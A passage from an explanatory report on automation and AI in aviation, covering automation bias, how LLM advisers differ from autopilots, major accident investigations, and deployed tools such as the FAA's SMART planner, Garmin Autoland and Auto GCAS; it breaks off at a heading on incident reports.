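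No crews flew the same scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so the trial can't show how many of these problems came from being alone. The captains had also not slept, but had waited in another room. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial in an Airbus A320 simulator that let pilots sleep. It compared three crews whose rest ended early with two whose rest ended on schedule. Both groups dealt with an engine fire about equally quickly. But one pilot who had just woken felt unfit to help, and the other pilot had to manage the fire alone. Pilots were also more tired and bored while flying by themselves than before or after.

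*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) bases its conclusions on a wider review of hazards. It cites research suggesting that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, recognise the danger and put on a mask. A pilot alone at the controls can't leave for the toilet. Pilots take about 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and the researchers found no device that could do this as well. They also found no replacement for the cross-checks that two pilots provide; software can check predictable tasks, but not every decision.

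EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can show well enough that flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. This is weaker than a finding that it would be dangerous. Rutten and colleagues couldn't judge whether the manufacturers' planned new systems would work, because the manufacturers hadn't given them details. EASA now wants to prove such technology in two-pilot cockpits first. The agency had signalled this months earlier, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025).

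IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, went further, telling ICAO that automation can't make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Tanja Harter of the European Cockpit Association described two rested pilots as "four eyes, two brains", according to Niles in *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. The A350 trial supports IFALPA's claim for current cockpits, but it can't show what future ones could do. Several of its pilots asked for a system that would suggest suitable airports as a second opinion, which is roughly what LeRAAT and DLR's Virtual Co-Pilot offer. Such a system would restore the lost cross-check only if a tired pilot, alone, would question its suggestions.

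### Accepting and rejecting advice

People can also reject good advice. In an experiment from before 2015, researchers recorded how controllers solved traffic conflicts, then showed them their own solutions as if software had produced them. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* reports that the controllers rejected 25% of these solutions. Distrust of automation could explain this, but controllers may also solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next.

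Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli used machine learning to personalise advice for air traffic controllers and tested it with 34 controllers in 2022. Controllers responded better to solutions that matched their own preferred spacing between aircraft, while making the reasons more transparent had no clear overall effect. Personalised advice may be easier to accept but less useful as a check, because software that copies a controller's habits may also copy the controller's blind spots.

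Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of success. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), an experiment with drone operators, records what people decide before and after they see the advice. This makes it possible to calculate two rates:

good switches = times people changed a wrong answer to match correct advice / times they had a chance to

good refusals = times people kept a right answer despite wrong advice / times they had a chance to

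Suppose a controller handles 100 conflicts. In 70, the controller and the software are both right at first. In 20, only the software is right, and the controller switches to its answer 15 times. In the other 10, only the controller is right, but keeps that answer only four times. The controller's accuracy rises from 80% to 89%, but accepting all the advice would have given 90%, so the controller's supervision made the result slightly worse. *Beyond Recommendations* cites several studies in which a person and an AI system together did worse than one of them alone.

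Explanations don't reliably stop people from relying on AI when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* summarises experiments in which explanations increased reliance even on wrong answers. They helped when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem unaided. For example, "Avoid this airport because a notice closes its runway until 06:00" is easy to check, but "This option has the lowest overall risk" is hard to check, and a longer justification may only make it sound better.

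Showing users how confident a system is has had mixed results. In one laboratory experiment, automated advice came with a label showing whether the system was somewhat or highly confident. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. People relied less on advice with the lower rating, but they also took longer and missed more of what they were looking for. Such a label can only be useful if the system's confidence falls when it lacks a relevant fact, and a system that has no data about a runway closure has no basis for lowering its confidence.

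Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. This could work for a crew planning a diversion in cruise, but not for a pilot on a take-off run. Deciding first would also give pilots some practice at the thinking that Casner's volunteers found hard. The controller experiments were all simulations, and there is little operational experience to compare them with. Carvell and colleagues note that controllers' current tools point out possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but don't suggest what to do.

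### What changes with a language model

Much of this research is about human attention, so it probably applies to people who supervise LLMs. A pilot who has received many good answers has less reason to check the next one, whatever software produced it. If an LLM's answer omits a fault, the pilot may also assume there isn't one.

A pilot can question an LLM, whereas an autopilot displays its mode but can't answer "Which notices did you use for this airport?" If the LLM's answer leaves out this morning's notice, the pilot has found the missing context. Questioning helps much less when the pilot can't check the answer. The model produces its explanation the same way as its advice, and the explanation may not describe what led to it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that fluent explanations also make advice more credible. In the Telluride trial, the two pilots who asked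 about the flaps would have been better off without an answer.

An LLM also has no fixed list of modes to learn. Pilots can study an autopilot's modes in a handbook, practise with them and see on a display which one is active, even if they often forget to look. An LLM's behaviour depends on its instructions, the documents it has retrieved, the earlier conversation and the wording of the question. Its answers can differ between identical situations, as they did in AeroCopilotBench, and an update can change them suddenly. A pilot who wrongly assumes that the model has a piece of context is making a mistake equivalent to forgetting an autopilot's mode. A display of the data the model has received, with the time of each item, would show some of these gaps, although pilots might overlook it as they overlook mode displays.

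An AI model that only gives advice leaves the pilot more time than an autopilot does, because the advice doesn't affect the aircraft until somebody acts on it. That advantage disappears if developers let the model operate the controls, or if the pilot starts following its advice automatically. A pilot who has received hundreds of good answers on ordinary flights will probably trust the model more on an unusual one, even though those answers are weak evidence of how well it will perform there.

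## What accident investigations show

Experiments can measure how often people miss a fact, but accident investigations are better at showing which facts matter on real flights. The accidents below show what can happen when software or people lack a relevant fact. The automation in all of them was conventional, so they do not measure how well a modern AI system would have handled the same situation.

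### A height of minus eight feet

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left-hand one gave a height of −8 feet. The altimeter did not flag the reading as faulty, so the autothrottle used it. The flaps were extended and the indicated height was below 27 feet, which normally means that an aircraft is about to touch down, so the autothrottle cut the engines to idle. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, and it kept following the path to the runway, raising the nose further as the aircraft slowed.

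The captain's display showed the false height and the first officer's showed the true one. Both displays also showed "RETARD", meaning reduced power, but the same word appears in an ordinary descent. The pilots expected reduced power anyway, because the controller had turned them towards the runway late, which forced them to descend and slow down at the same time.

At 750 feet, while the crew were still completing the landing checklist, the speed fell below the 144 knots they had selected. They reacted only at 460 feet, when the control column shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took over, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back. Someone set full power nine seconds after the warning, but by then the aircraft had stalled too low to recover, and nine people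 died in the crash.

The Board also commissioned a study of the crew's behaviour, Dekker's (2009) *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, which describes the accident as an automation surprise. For about 70 seconds the aircraft did what the pilots wanted. Then they had to notice that the autothrottle had not restored power. They had discussed the faulty left altimeter earlier and were using the right-hand autopilot. Their manuals did not explain that the autothrottle would still rely on the left altimeter, so they may have thought they had already dealt with the problem.

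The Board agreed that the crew could not have known this, but it gave more weight to their failure to watch the speed. It also noted that the airline's rules required pilots to abandon an approach in poor visibility if they had not finished preparing by 1,000 feet. Dekker found no persuasive evidence of a rushed approach and thought that continuing would have looked reasonable at the time. Both views can be right. The 1,000-foot rule protects even pilots who don't know what is wrong, much as a cautious climb clearance keeps two aircraft apart even if one climbs slowly.

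### A drop from level flight

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. Three units each measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. One unit began occasionally sending false values, probably because it had attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, explains why the flight control computers accepted the false values.

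The computers normally averaged the angles from the first two units and checked the result against the third. If either of the first two differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This handled a single false value, but not a second that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers then treated an aircraft in level flight as if its angle of attack were dangerously high and pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt. A second, milder drop followed within three minutes.

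The pilots could see that the autopilot had disconnected and were receiving a stream of warnings, most of them false, but no message indicated that the unit's angle of attack value was wrong. They had only two minutes between the first false values and the first drop, and the ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate. The other two units supplied the correct angle throughout, but the rule for choosing between the three had an exception that peer reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment had all failed to find.

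This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. The ATSB considered that rate acceptable for a "hazardous" failure, which is less severe than a "catastrophic" one and usually limited to one per 10 million hours. One event in 28 million hours is below that limit, but it is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7 per 10 million, so the whole fleet's flying record was not quite enough to show that the design met the requirement.

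### An autopilot that disconnected for good reason

On Air France flight 447, the automation correctly detected that its data was unreliable. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic on the night of 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The aircraft was still flying level at a normal speed, and the probes started working again within about a minute.

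The two co-pilots could see that the autopilot had disconnected and that their speed readings had changed. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed but displayed no clear message about it. The crew did not connect what they saw with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

On Air France Flight 447, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that the cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack, which would have shown the stall. The warning later became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. If a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the speed reading rose and the warning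 came back. The captain, who had been resting, returned after a minute and a half. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

It was sensible for the autopilot to stop when the speed readings disagreed, but the pilots had to take over suddenly, at night and in turbulence, without being told clearly what the computers had found. Similarly, an AI system that recognises when it lacks a fact would also have to tell the crew which fact was missing, early enough for them to act.

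### One sensor and a function the crew had not heard of

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a false sensor reading caused a function called MCAS to lower the aircraft's nose repeatedly. MCAS activated if the angle of attack became too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On Lion Air flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall, although it was climbing normally.

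The pilots saw conflicting speeds and altitudes and felt a stall warning, and the nose kept dropping. Each time the captain brought it back up, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. He brought it up more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who corrected less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The crew's manual did not describe MCAS, and an alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed did not work on their aircraft.

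Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Boeing and the FAA had already told airlines that if MCAS wrongly lowered the nose, crews should switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS used. The crew did so, but they had left the engines near take-off power, and the resulting speed apparently put too much force on the tail for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The Ethiopian investigators put most of the blame on MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that it was a cause, but thought the report should have said more about how the crew handled the speed.

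Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted nose-down movement. In 2019, the NTSB found that the simulator tests behind this assumption had reproduced the movement without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Test pilots therefore faced a much clearer problem than the crews in the two accidents. The accidents led regulators to change how they certify such systems.

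### Crews who departed from the expected sequence

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost nearly all thrust from both engines. The checklist for losing both engines was written for an aircraft at cruising altitude, with time to restart an engine. The crew had about three and a half minutes and completed only around a third of the checklist. The captain started the auxiliary power unit almost at once, although this step came much later in the checklist. He judged that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

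In its 2010 report, the NTSB credited the pilots' decisions and teamwork, including starting the auxiliary power unit early. This kept the electrical system running, so the Airbus A320's flight control software could still prevent a stall when the captain pulled the nose up before touchdown. The investigators also credited the cabin crew, the ferries that arrived within minutes, and the rafts the aircraft happened to carry, which were meant for long flights over water and not required on this route. Daylight and good visibility also helped.

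Some pilots who turned back immediately in a simulator reached a runway, but they knew in advance what would happen. When investigators added 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the simulated flight crashed.

An engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst after leaving Singapore on 4 November 2010, and fragments cut fuel lines, wiring and hydraulics. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through dozens of computer messages. They did not transfer fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, because they could not be sure that the damaged system would hold it. When the landing-distance software gave no result, they reconsidered their inputs, including the runway condition, which was dry. A new calculation showed that they could stop with 100 metres to spare.

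On the ground, fuel was leaking near very hot brakes and one engine would not shut down. An immediate evacuation would have sent passengers down slides into that area, so the crew kept everyone on board while firefighters made it safer. Nobody was hurt.

The Australian investigators' report is mainly about the faulty oil pipe that destroyed the engine, so it is less useful than the NTSB's report for judging how much the crew contributed. Because the aircraft's systems were duplicated, enough of them still worked for a controlled landing, and a brief fire inside a fuel tank went out by itself. The flight also happened to have five pilots in the cockpit because two senior captains were carrying out checks.

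The crews of flights 1549 and 32 followed most of their procedures and changed particular steps for reasons they could state, such as low height or leaking fuel. An AI system that scored well by completing every checklist in order might have done worse. But departing from a procedure is not a skill in itself, since the captain of the AirAsia aircraft that crashed in 2014 also departed from one.

### People who lacked a fact

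On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working two positions, while maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the software that warns of conflicts. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which exchange data to coordinate their instructions, directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

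Here the crew followed the controller's mistaken instruction instead of the correct automated one. The controller did not know that the Boeing was descending, and he told the Tupolev's crew to look for it in the wrong direction. In their 2004 report, the German investigators listed the crew's decision to keep descending as an immediate cause. But they also found that the international rules on these systems were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss company had tolerated having only one controller at work at night. Later rules made clear that pilots should follow the system even when a controller contradicts it. The case is useful to compare with the experiments on automation bias because it shows that relying too much on a human instruction can also be fatal.

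Before the collision near Washington on 29 January 2025, several people each knew part of what was happening. An airliner with 64 people aboard was approaching Reagan National Airport at night, and the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. To do so, the airliner had to circle across the route of an Army helicopter with a crew of three. The two aircraft collided over the Potomac River, and nobody survived. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the Board's analysis, which makes it possible to trace where each fact was lost.

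| Fact | Who lacked it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The airliner was circling to runway 33 | Helicopter crew | Poor reception removed the word "circling" |
| The helicopter should pass behind the airliner | Helicopter crew | One of them pressed the transmit switch as the controller spoke |
| The helicopter's reports of its position | Airliner crew | Helicopters transmitted on a separate frequency |
| The helicopter was above its height limit | Helicopter crew | Their altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low |
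| The helicopter crew had not identified the airliner | Controller | The instructor pilot had said that he could see it |

The helicopter's instructor pilot reported seeing the airliner almost as soon as the controller mentioned it, when the plane was one of several points of light near the horizon. Only 5% to 7% of arrivals from the south used runway 33, so he probably expected an aircraft bound for runway 1, on his right. Six seconds before the collision, he told the pilot to move left. That would have taken the helicopter away from traffic for runway 1, but the airliner was coming from the left.

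The controller was handling up to 12 aircraft and doing two jobs that the tower could have split between two people. Helicopter crews routinely offered to keep clear of aircraft they could see, and because this had worked so often, he expected it to work again. A conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision, but such alerts were audible during 18 of his transmissions in the half hour before the accident, and Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. He asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight, but he did not tell them where to look, and he did not order either aircraft to turn.

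The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, rather than with these individual mistakes. Better conventional automation might also have prevented the accident. The airliner's collision-avoidance system warned of nearby traffic, but it was designed not to give instructions to climb or descend at such a low height. In simulations of the accident, a newer system that can give these instructions at lower heights reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. It would have needed to work out only where the two aircraft were going, without inferring what the instructor pilot believed.

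### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study flights that went wrong, so their reports cannot show how often the same circumstances end well. The late turn towards the runway helps to explain why idle power did not surprise the Turkish Airlines pilots. But controllers at Schiphol used such short approaches for more than half the landings on that runway, so finding one in a single accident is unsurprising and does not show that short approaches are dangerous in general.

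The Dutch Safety Board (2010) adds in a summary that other crews had always handled similar altimeter faults. Most did not report the fault, and none of the 550 safety reports that Turkish Airlines received from its pilots in 2008 mentioned it. Nobody can calculate how likely a crew was to mishandle the fault, or compare that rate with an AI system's, without knowing how many crews encountered it and coped.

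Hindsight also makes the relevant fact look obvious. Dekker distinguishes between data that were available and data that people could realistically have observed while doing everything else. Readers of the Dutch report know from the start that the altimeter matters, but the crew's first sign of the fault was a landing gear horn that sounded on and off from 8,000 feet while the controller talked to other aircraft. Their manuals did not explain why the horn was sounding.

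Tests of AI based on accidents have the same problem if the question points out the altimeter reading. A fairer test would give the system everything the crew could see and hear, in the same order and at the same speed, and would include many flights where an odd reading made no difference.

Even a complete recording does not show what people were thinking. The conclusion that the helicopter's instructor pilot was looking at the wrong aircraft rests on his quick reply, his instruction to move left and the fact that he never pointed out the airliner to his colleague. This explanation is persuasive, but the pilot could not confirm it. Dekker accepts that others may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, as the Board partly did.

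Averted accidents could fill some of the gaps in accident investigations, but they are usually documented in much less detail. The night before the Lion Air accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely in Jakarta. Their written report mentioned neither the stall warning nor the switches, so the mechanics and the next crew did not learn what had worked. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their collision-avoidance system. Japan's report on that incident appeared only after the Überlingen collision.

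The data on close encounters near Washington was much better. The NTSB counted 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to the data, and its controllers had repeatedly raised concerns, but it did not move the helicopter route until after the collision.

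## What systems already in service show

Systems in daily use can show some of what accident reports leave out. How much contextual reasoning a system needs depends largely on what its operator lets it do. If software that plans traffic misses a fact, people may have hours to supply it. If software flies the aircraft, there may be nobody to correct it, so engineers have mostly given it narrow tasks. Tools that advise or warn fall in between, and AI agents that separate traffic on their own are still experimental.

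### Planning traffic around Washington

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) at the three main airports around Washington. The Boston company Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The contract also pays for new traffic-flow software for the FAA's national command centre. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes SMART as an addition to that software.

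SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends different routes or departure times, preferably before the aircraft leave. If 40 flights are due at an airport between five and six o'clock but a forecast storm will cut its capacity to 30, the software might recommend that some flights leave later and others go around the storm. Without such a tool, staff often have to gather this information from several screens and spreadsheets.

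MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes an FAA statement that agency staff review every recommendation and that managers at local facilities can decline it. A local manager can therefore consider a fact that none of the 200 streams contains, for example that a trainee will be working the busiest position.

The tool's stated purpose is to cut delays and cancellations. FedScoop reports that it isn't meant to improve safety, but the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a pre-launch fact sheet, says that controllers keep aircraft safely separated and that SMART "helps them do that". Minutes saved are good evidence that the tool reduces delays, but the FAA would need other evidence, such as fewer overloaded sectors, to support a safety claim.

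### Objections and replies

On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called on the FAA to suspend it. He said the agency should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system on which people's lives depended. According to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he had heard that day that the FAA had neither consulted controllers on the design nor trained them to use it. The controllers' union, NATCA, said it had not helped design, test or implement SMART and so couldn't comment on how the system would affect its members, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

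Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR that the software does the computation and a traffic manager makes every decision. He attributed much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity and invited critics to see the technology. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also promised that a human would always manage American airspace.

A conversation with the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of Beyer's worries by 2 October, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). A week later, however, Beyer helped lead a letter asking the FAA to pause SMART. The agency must first show that SMART was safe through controllers' feedback and independently verified tests, he said in a statement quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports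 that the letter also asked how SMART would perform during severe weather or equipment outages, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an incident.

Twenty-three House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate the FAA's AI-based air traffic tools on 13 October. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that the lawmakers worried SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". They also questioned why the FAA had started in such congested airspace.

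Beyer's original objection overstated what SMART does. SMART gives no instructions to aircraft, so a bad forecast would normally cause a delay, not a collision. The FAA describes it as predictive software, not as an LLM, which makes outdated or missing data a more likely problem than invented facts. But a bad plan could still send too many aircraft into one sector for controllers to handle. Human review helps only if the reviewer notices the problem, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers are less likely to notice after a long run of good recommendations. The complaint about consultation is stronger than the one about risk to lives, because controllers are well placed to know which facts the data streams leave out.

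### What the FAA has published since

On 10 November, day 50 of a planned 90-day validation period, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of the centres that handle aircraft between airports. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports the agency's early results, in which 180 flights each saved about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports that the FAA's best example is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes.

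These results suggest that SMART can find better routes, but they don't show how often it does. An average over flights that saved time leaves out recommendations that staff declined and any that made a flight longer. Each saving is also an estimate, since the same flight can't be flown on both routes. A shortcut for one aircraft may also delay another. The FAA could get better evidence by using SMART's recommendations only on randomly chosen days and comparing delays across the whole network with those on other days.

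At a House hearing on 1 December, Bedford said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines. When a congressman asked which benchmarks would show that it was ready to expand, Bedford mentioned a safety officer assigned to the project and SMART's separation from controllers' systems, but named no benchmarks, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He also described a storm that had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture indicated, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. This is plausible, but to test it, the FAA would need to run the software using only the data available at the time.

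Three days after the expansion, a communications failure stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Duffy said SMART could not have caused it because it has no connection to the two main systems that controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Bedford's later account to Congress supports this. He said a contractor's technician in Arkansas tried to connect a new router to a fibre-optic line without knowing that the line had a fault. The technician forced the change through, and the resulting flood of signals on a backup line shut down the network. The contractor, L3Harris, instead emphasised an incompatibility between two types of router, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

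By Bedford's account, a person who lacked a relevant fact triggered the failure, and no AI was involved. The outage is still relevant to the lawmakers' question about how SMART performs when equipment fails. At least 827 flights had diverted by early evening. A record of what SMART recommended that afternoon, and how much of its data was out of date, would be better evidence of how it handles unusual situations than the average saving on 180 flights.

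### Advice and warnings

Air Space Intelligence also sells Flyways AI, a similar tool for the dispatchers who plan individual flights. Alaska Airlines, one of several carriers that use it, reported in 2021 that its dispatchers had accepted about a third of the recommendations during a six-month trial. Dispatchers may have declined the others because they knew facts the software lacked, distrusted it, or were too busy to consider a change. An airline that recorded the reason for each refusal could find out which facts the software was missing.

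Warning systems usually need less information than systems that give advice, but they depend on somebody responding. At Haneda, nobody responded to a correct warning. In a case NATCA (2019) describes, software alerted a tower controller that an aircraft was not lined up with its intended runway, and the controller told the pilot to abandon the landing. The aircraft passed 600 and 700 feet above two airliners on a taxiway. The software had to compare the aircraft's path with a map of the airport, but it didn't need to work out why the pilot had made the mistake.

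Since the Überlingen collision, the rules have clearly put the instructions of airliners' collision-avoidance systems ahead of the controller's. The controller generally has far more context, including the weather, the flight plans and the other traffic. But the International Federation of Airworthiness points out that the radar display updates only at intervals, so the controller may not see a conflict in time. In the last seconds before a collision, the positions and speeds of the two aircraft matter more than everything else the controller knows.

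### An emergency landing based on a false assumption

Garmin's Autoland can take over a small aircraft in an emergency, choose an airport and land without a pilot's help. Its first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 that had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the loss of pressure triggered the emergency system. The software selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and flew there. On the radio, a synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes.

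The aircraft landed safely. Nobody needed medical treatment at the scene, according to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots. The next day a crew flew the King Air to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, low enough that the cabin did not need to be pressurised.

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that neither pilot had been incapacitated. Its chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the pilots chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored it and were ready to take over. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that pilots can switch Autoland off once it has started.

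The operator has an interest in this account, but some independent evidence supports it. Ryan Barstad, a pilot who had just taken off from the same airport, told AIN that he heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of pressure on the emergency frequency. Other reports seem to conflict with this. AOPA wrote that the crew made no radio calls of their own, and according to AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers. The crew may have made a few calls on the emergency frequency that the controllers handling the flight didn't hear or couldn't answer.

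Autoland is conventional automation. Its engineers decided in advance that a dangerous loss of pressure should start the system, and they also chose which airports would be suitable and what the voice would announce. The software could not infer that the pilots were conscious from hearing one of them speak on the radio through an oxygen mask. The rule's assumption that the pilots are incapacitated is sometimes false, but the rule is sensible because people without extra oxygen at 23,000 feet can think clearly for only a few minutes.

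| | If the pilots are unconscious | If the pilots are awake |
|---|---|---|
| Autoland takes over | It probably saves their lives | They land safely, with some disruption to other traffic |
| Autoland does nothing | They probably die | They fly the aircraft themselves |

Taking over is acceptable in both columns, so the software can act without knowing which situation it is in. Controllers use the same principle when they give a climb clearance that is safe whether the aircraft climbs quickly or slowly.

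The false announcement still had consequences. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, changed another pilot's landing plans and made a third aircraft wait because the airport was closed. If two aircraft had needed help at once, a wrong report about the pilots could have affected which one the controller helped first. The controller handled the uncertainty well, clearing the King Air to land on any runway in case the crew could hear.

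Townsley called the system "all-or-nothing". The pilots apparently couldn't correct the announcement without giving up the automatic landing. A button that changed the message to "pilots conscious, Autoland flying" would have corrected the false impression without any AI.

More than 1,700 aircraft have Autoland, but one success in one emergency is very weak evidence of its reliability. That result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Confidence in the system therefore has to come mainly from Garmin's certification testing and analysis.

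### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force has more experience with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control for only a few seconds. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force developed the system, and it entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. Its software repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the software flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

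A rough calculation shows why this has to be automatic. If an aircraft dives at speed v and angle γ, and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity (g), it loses a height of about

v² × (1 − cos γ) / 4g

An aircraft pulling out of a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) loses roughly 470 metres, or 1,500 feet, of altitude. Each second of delay before the pull-up adds 580 feet to that loss. A pilot who has passed out may need many seconds to regain consciousness.

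In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. An instructor in another aircraft shouted at him to recover, but the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it up before he did. By 2019, the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, one of which had two people aboard. Later counts put the number of pilots saved above ten.

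The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and it does so with very little contextual reasoning. The right response is the same whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. The designers also made the system act so late that an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. This keeps unwanted activations rare, which matters because pilots would switch off a system that often interfered.

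The saves are good evidence that Auto GCAS works, particularly those in which the pilot was unconscious and could not have recovered in time. Their number isn't a success rate, though, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. Auto GCAS also can't avoid an obstacle that is missing from its map, and it has to let a pilot approach the ground to land.

Automation can be dangerous even when its task is narrow, as it was for MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. An unnecessary pull-up at a safe height or landing at a suitable airport is usually harmless, but a false activation of MCAS shortly after take-off could cause a dive that killed everyone on board. Before letting software act alone, designers therefore need to consider what will happen if it acts when it shouldn't.

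### Incident reports about AI tools

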